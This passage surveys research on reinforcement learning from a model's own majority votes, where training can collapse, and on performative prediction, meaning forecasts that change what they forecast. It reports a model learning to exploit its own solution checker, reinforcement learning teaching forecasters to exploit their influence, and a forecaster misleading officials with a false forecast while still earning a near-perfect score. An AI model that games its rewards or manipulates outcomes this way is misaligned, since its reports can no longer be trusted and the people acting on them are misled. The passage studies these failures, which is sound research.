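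Sharpening mostly strengthens what a model already prefers. He et al. trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding its confidence in its own responses. On 22 of them, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

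The gains can reverse when the model trains on more problems. He et al. used the majority reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it improved as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Later its accuracy fell, even as it agreed more often with its own majority answer. Changing the training settings delayed this collapse, but even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

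The model remained stable for all 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. When trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, the model learned the wrong answers but still improved on two other sets of problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and they recommend this kind of training for small, specialized sets of questions.

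*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a more specific explanation of collapse. A change that affects all answers alike, such as a preference for a certain number, can gain support from the votes on every problem, while a change that helps with one problem gains support only from that problem, so the shared change's advantage grows with the size of the training set. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to everything, which makes every vote unanimous. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, the theory's forecasts were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

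Some models last much longer than others before they collapse. In a comparison of seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. therefore propose using a short run of majority training to test which model to develop further. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would need, and no correct answers.

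Collapse can also be harder to undo than to prevent. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studied a term in the training objective that encourages a model to keep exploring other answers. In two pairs of runs on 64 questions, a collapsed model recovered only when the weight on this term was 0.16 to 0.21 higher than the weight at which a healthy model collapsed.

### Getting the label from somewhere else

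*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when the agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out some answers. This helps with weak majorities, but not with a mistake the model makes nearly every time. *Co-RL* has models learn from each other's votes instead of their own, which can correct an error that only one of them makes.

Another response is to check the answer by a different method. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking it with a tool can overturn it. He et al. favour rewards based on this kind of check, such as running a program against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker, because the check remains reliable as the model changes.

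They also had the model check its own solutions to the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. At around 200 steps, the model's judgments became less accurate as it found ways to exploit the check, but they then recovered, and its real success rate kept rising. An instruction-trained version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version, without instruction training, succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so even an easy check requires a model that can follow its instructions.

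## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some beliefs change the facts they are about, unlike a forecast of rain, which has no effect on the weather. Pruss (2018), in *Epistemic scores and consistency*, imagines someone choosing how strongly to believe the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.1". If their credence is below 0.1, the sentence is true and the right credence would have been 1; otherwise, it is false and the right credence would have been 0. Someone who starts at 0 and keeps correcting the mistake alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

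Some credences still have a lower loss than others. If the credence is below 0.1, the sentence is true and the Brier loss is more than 0.81. If the credence is 0.1 or higher, the sentence is false and the loss is the credence squared, which is lowest at 0.1. But someone who remembers choosing 0.1 can be almost certain that the sentence is false, which conflicts with a credence of 0.1. Pruss points out that the usual theorems showing that minimizing expected loss requires consistency don't cover cases where the truth depends on the belief.

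This person has no stable belief because of the sudden jump at 0.1. If an event's probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the probability that results from making it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, but it may have a higher expected loss than other forecasts.

### An accurate forecast with the highest loss

Suppose a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, and readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes q, the probability of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8q. The only fixed point is 0.5. The expected Brier loss is

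(0.1 + 0.8q)(1−q)² + (0.9 − 0.8q)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q(1−q).

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast has the highest expected loss. Publishing 0 instead adds 0.01 to the loss because it is inaccurate, but lowers it by 0.16 because it makes the outcome much easier to predict. Expected log loss is also lowest at inaccurate forecasts, about 0.04 and 0.96. When the forecast is 0.04, for example, the probability of a run is 0.13.

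The forecaster who publishes 0 can consistently believe that the probability is 0.1. If the probability stayed at 0.1, that belief would recommend publishing 0.1, because the expected loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.10 for publishing 0. But publishing 0.1 would raise the probability to 0.18 and the expected loss to 0.15. So the recommendation depends on whether the calculation includes the forecast's effect on the probability. Pruss's thinker can't separate belief from report, because the belief itself changes the facts.

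### Correcting errors or exploiting influence

One kind of learner publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and publishes that rate next time. Starting from 0, its forecast moves to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5 each time, and reaches 0.494 after 20 rounds. Each step corrects an error in the previous forecast, but the expected loss rises from 0.10 to almost 0.25. Another kind of learner tries many forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest average loss, so it ends up forecasting 0 or 1.

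Gradient descent can behave in either way, as Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Let y be 1 if a run follows and 0 if not. Ordinary training treats y as a fixed number and differentiates the loss (q − y)², which gives 2(q − y). On average this is

2(q − 0.1 − 0.8q) = 0.4(q − 0.5),

so descent moves the forecast towards 0.5. If we instead differentiate the expected loss, including the effect of q on the probability of a run, we get −1.2(q − 0.5). The sign is reversed, and descent moves the forecast away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. Programmers call the first approach a "stop-gradient", because it blocks the part of the derivative that passes through the forecast's influence.

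A model trained on historical records gains nothing by learning to influence events, since its predictions can't change the records. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its influence, because it usually makes outputs more likely if high rewards followed them, whatever the reason. This problem didn't arise when Damani and colleagues trained stated confidence on a Brier reward, because the model stated its confidence after answering and so couldn't affect whether the answer was right. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that developers who choose between training methods by total loss may unknowingly select one that exploits the model's influence.

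Treutlein and Hudson consider fixed-point forecasts safer because they are honest and the system doesn't choose among them for a purpose of its own. But the outcome can depend heavily on the starting forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives another version of the bank example, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated correction takes a forecast of 0.55 to 0.1 and a forecast of 0.65 to 0.9. Two learners following the same honest procedure could therefore end up with very different chances of a run.

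### Why a better loss is not enough

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper loss guarantees honest reports once forecasts have influence. For any such loss and any fixed point with no probability equal to 0 or 1, they construct a case where that point is the only fixed point but another forecast has a lower expected loss. Such cases exist even when changing the forecast always changes the outcome probabilities by a smaller amount. They also show that if the way outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, and the loss is smooth too, a fixed point of this kind has zero probability of being the best forecast.

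The earlier formula for the expected Brier loss, p(1−p) + (q−p)², shows why, if p is now the probability that results from publishing q. At a fixed point, q equals p, so the second term is zero. Moving the forecast by a small amount d changes the first term in proportion to d but increases the second only in proportion to d², so a small enough move that makes the outcome more predictable lowers the total. The exceptions are when the forecast has no influence at that point, or when p is exactly 0.5, where p(1−p) is flat. The newspaper example has its fixed point at 0.5, but the loss is at its highest there.

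*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the probability of heads is 0.6 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast probability of heads, then the fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting probability, is 0.75, with an expected squared loss of 0.188. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.83, which makes the probability of heads 0.77 and the expected loss 0.183.

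Oesterheld and colleagues also bound how wrong the best forecast can be. Let L be the most that the probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. With two outcomes and the Brier loss,

|q − p| ≤ L|q − 0.5|.

For the coin, L is 0.2 and the bound is 0.067, which equals the error of the best forecast. If L is below 1, the best forecast is also within L|q − 0.5|/(1 − L) of the fixed point. This second bound is useful for the coin but not for the newspaper, where L is 0.8 and the bound at a forecast of 0 is 2.

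If there are only two outcomes and L is known, some proper loss can make this error as small as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues use penalties that grow exponentially with the forecast. With such a loss chosen to keep the newspaper's error to at most 0.01, the best forecast is 0.55 and the resulting probability is 0.54. However, this loss penalizes a given small error about 600,000 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half, so a model trained on it might predict probabilities near one half badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every loss with such a guarantee penalizes errors exponentially more unevenly as the permitted error shrinks.

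With three outcomes, even this is impossible. For small L, one must allow an error at least proportional to L, whichever proper loss one chooses. In simulations with five outcomes, the Brier loss and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the best forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities. These were toy cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how much real forecasts would be distorted. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper losses can reward manipulation in a two-outcome model, and proposed a simple class of scores that prevents this in that model.

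### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues study whole predictors instead of single forecasts. A predictor is performatively stable if, on the data that result from using it, no other predictor has a lower expected loss. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that result from its own use. In the newspaper example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

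*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Stability resembles immodesty, except that the predictor is evaluated against those data rather than by its own beliefs. The paper also proves that a predictor is nearly stable under squared error if it is nearly multicalibrated on the data it induces, for a suitable collection of groups.

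Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable predictor if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how far the data move when the predictor's parameters change, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast under the Brier loss, γ and β are equal, so the newspaper's factor is 0.8, as in the sequence above. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. If the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, like someone correcting their belief in Pruss's sentence.

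They also prove that stable and optimal predictors are close together when the influence is small and the loss is sufficiently curved. In the newspaper example, the bound on the distance is 0.8 and the actual distance is 0.5, so the guarantee holds but isn't much help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that methods for finding stable points can even converge to the choice with the highest expected loss, as repeated correction does in this example.

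Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a logistic regression model that predicted loan defaults, using real credit records and simulated responses from applicants. Applicants could, for example, change their number of open credit lines to appear less risky, which altered the model's inputs but not who defaulted. Retraining converged after a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded too strongly. This supports the convergence theory, but because the responses were simulated, it doesn't show how strongly real applicants react. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) extends the analysis to models that learn from one example at a time.

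### A separate forecast for each response

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Many cases follow only if the officials do nothing. No single probability can be right, but the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision.

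A proper loss can still reward lying when forecasts affect decisions. Suppose distancing would leave a 50% chance of many cases, doing nothing would make them certain, and officials choose whichever option has the lower forecast probability of many cases. Honest forecasts lead to distancing and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who gives probabilities of 1 for distancing and 0.99 for doing nothing persuades the officials to do nothing. Many cases follow, the loss is 0.0001, and nobody finds out that the forecast for distancing was false.

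Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for ordinary proper losses and offer two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's goals. The other penalizes only the difference between the forecast q and the probability p it produces, without rewarding predictable outcomes. For example, if two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, follow the same forecast, then (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages (q − p)². This is zero only when the forecast is accurate, so the newspaper's best forecast would be 0.5. Two independent outcomes are hard to get, however, since one bank provides only one.

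### Adopting a belief for its effects

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should ever adopt a belief because holding it would improve their accuracy. In 2013, Hilary Greaves described a case in which Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If Emily's credence that the first child is there is x, each of the others will come out with probability 1 − x/2. If she is certain that the first child is there, her best credence that each of the ten will come out is one half, and her total expected Brier loss is 2.5. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, she loses 1 on that belief but can predict the other ten perfectly, so she minimizes her total loss by denying what she sees.

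Greaves compared several ways of applying decision theory to belief. A version of causal decision theory gave sensible advice in most of her cases, but no version seemed to match intuition in all of them. Oesterheld and colleagues connect this debate to forecasting. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates a belief assuming one holds it, corresponds to choosing the forecast with the lowest resulting loss. A deliberational causal theory, which accepts only beliefs that still look best once one expects to hold them, leads to fixed points.

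Also in 2013, Michael Caie argued that pursuing accuracy can require inconsistent probabilities. One example is the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5", with inaccuracy measured as the sum of the Brier losses on the sentence and its negation. The lowest possible loss is 0.25, which comes from giving the sentence 0.5 and its negation 1. These credences are inconsistent because they add up to 1.5 rather than 1. The best consistent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has a loss of 0.50.

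Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply that beliefs should fit the world, whereas actions change the world to fit our goals. On their view, we should judge a belief by how well it matches the facts, without crediting it for making the facts easier to match. Emily should then believe that the child is there. That seems right, and the view also protects the usual accuracy arguments for consistent probabilities, which compare beliefs while holding the facts fixed. But it means that pursuing accuracy can't be the same as choosing whatever belief has the most accurate results.

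Fit is a weaker guide when a belief is self-fulfilling. Greaves also describes a man about to leap across a chasm, whose chance of success equals his confidence in succeeding. Every degree of confidence is a fixed point, so he can't choose among them by fit alone. Minimizing expected Brier loss narrows the choice to 0 and 1, but certainty that he will fall is as accurate as certainty that he will make it.
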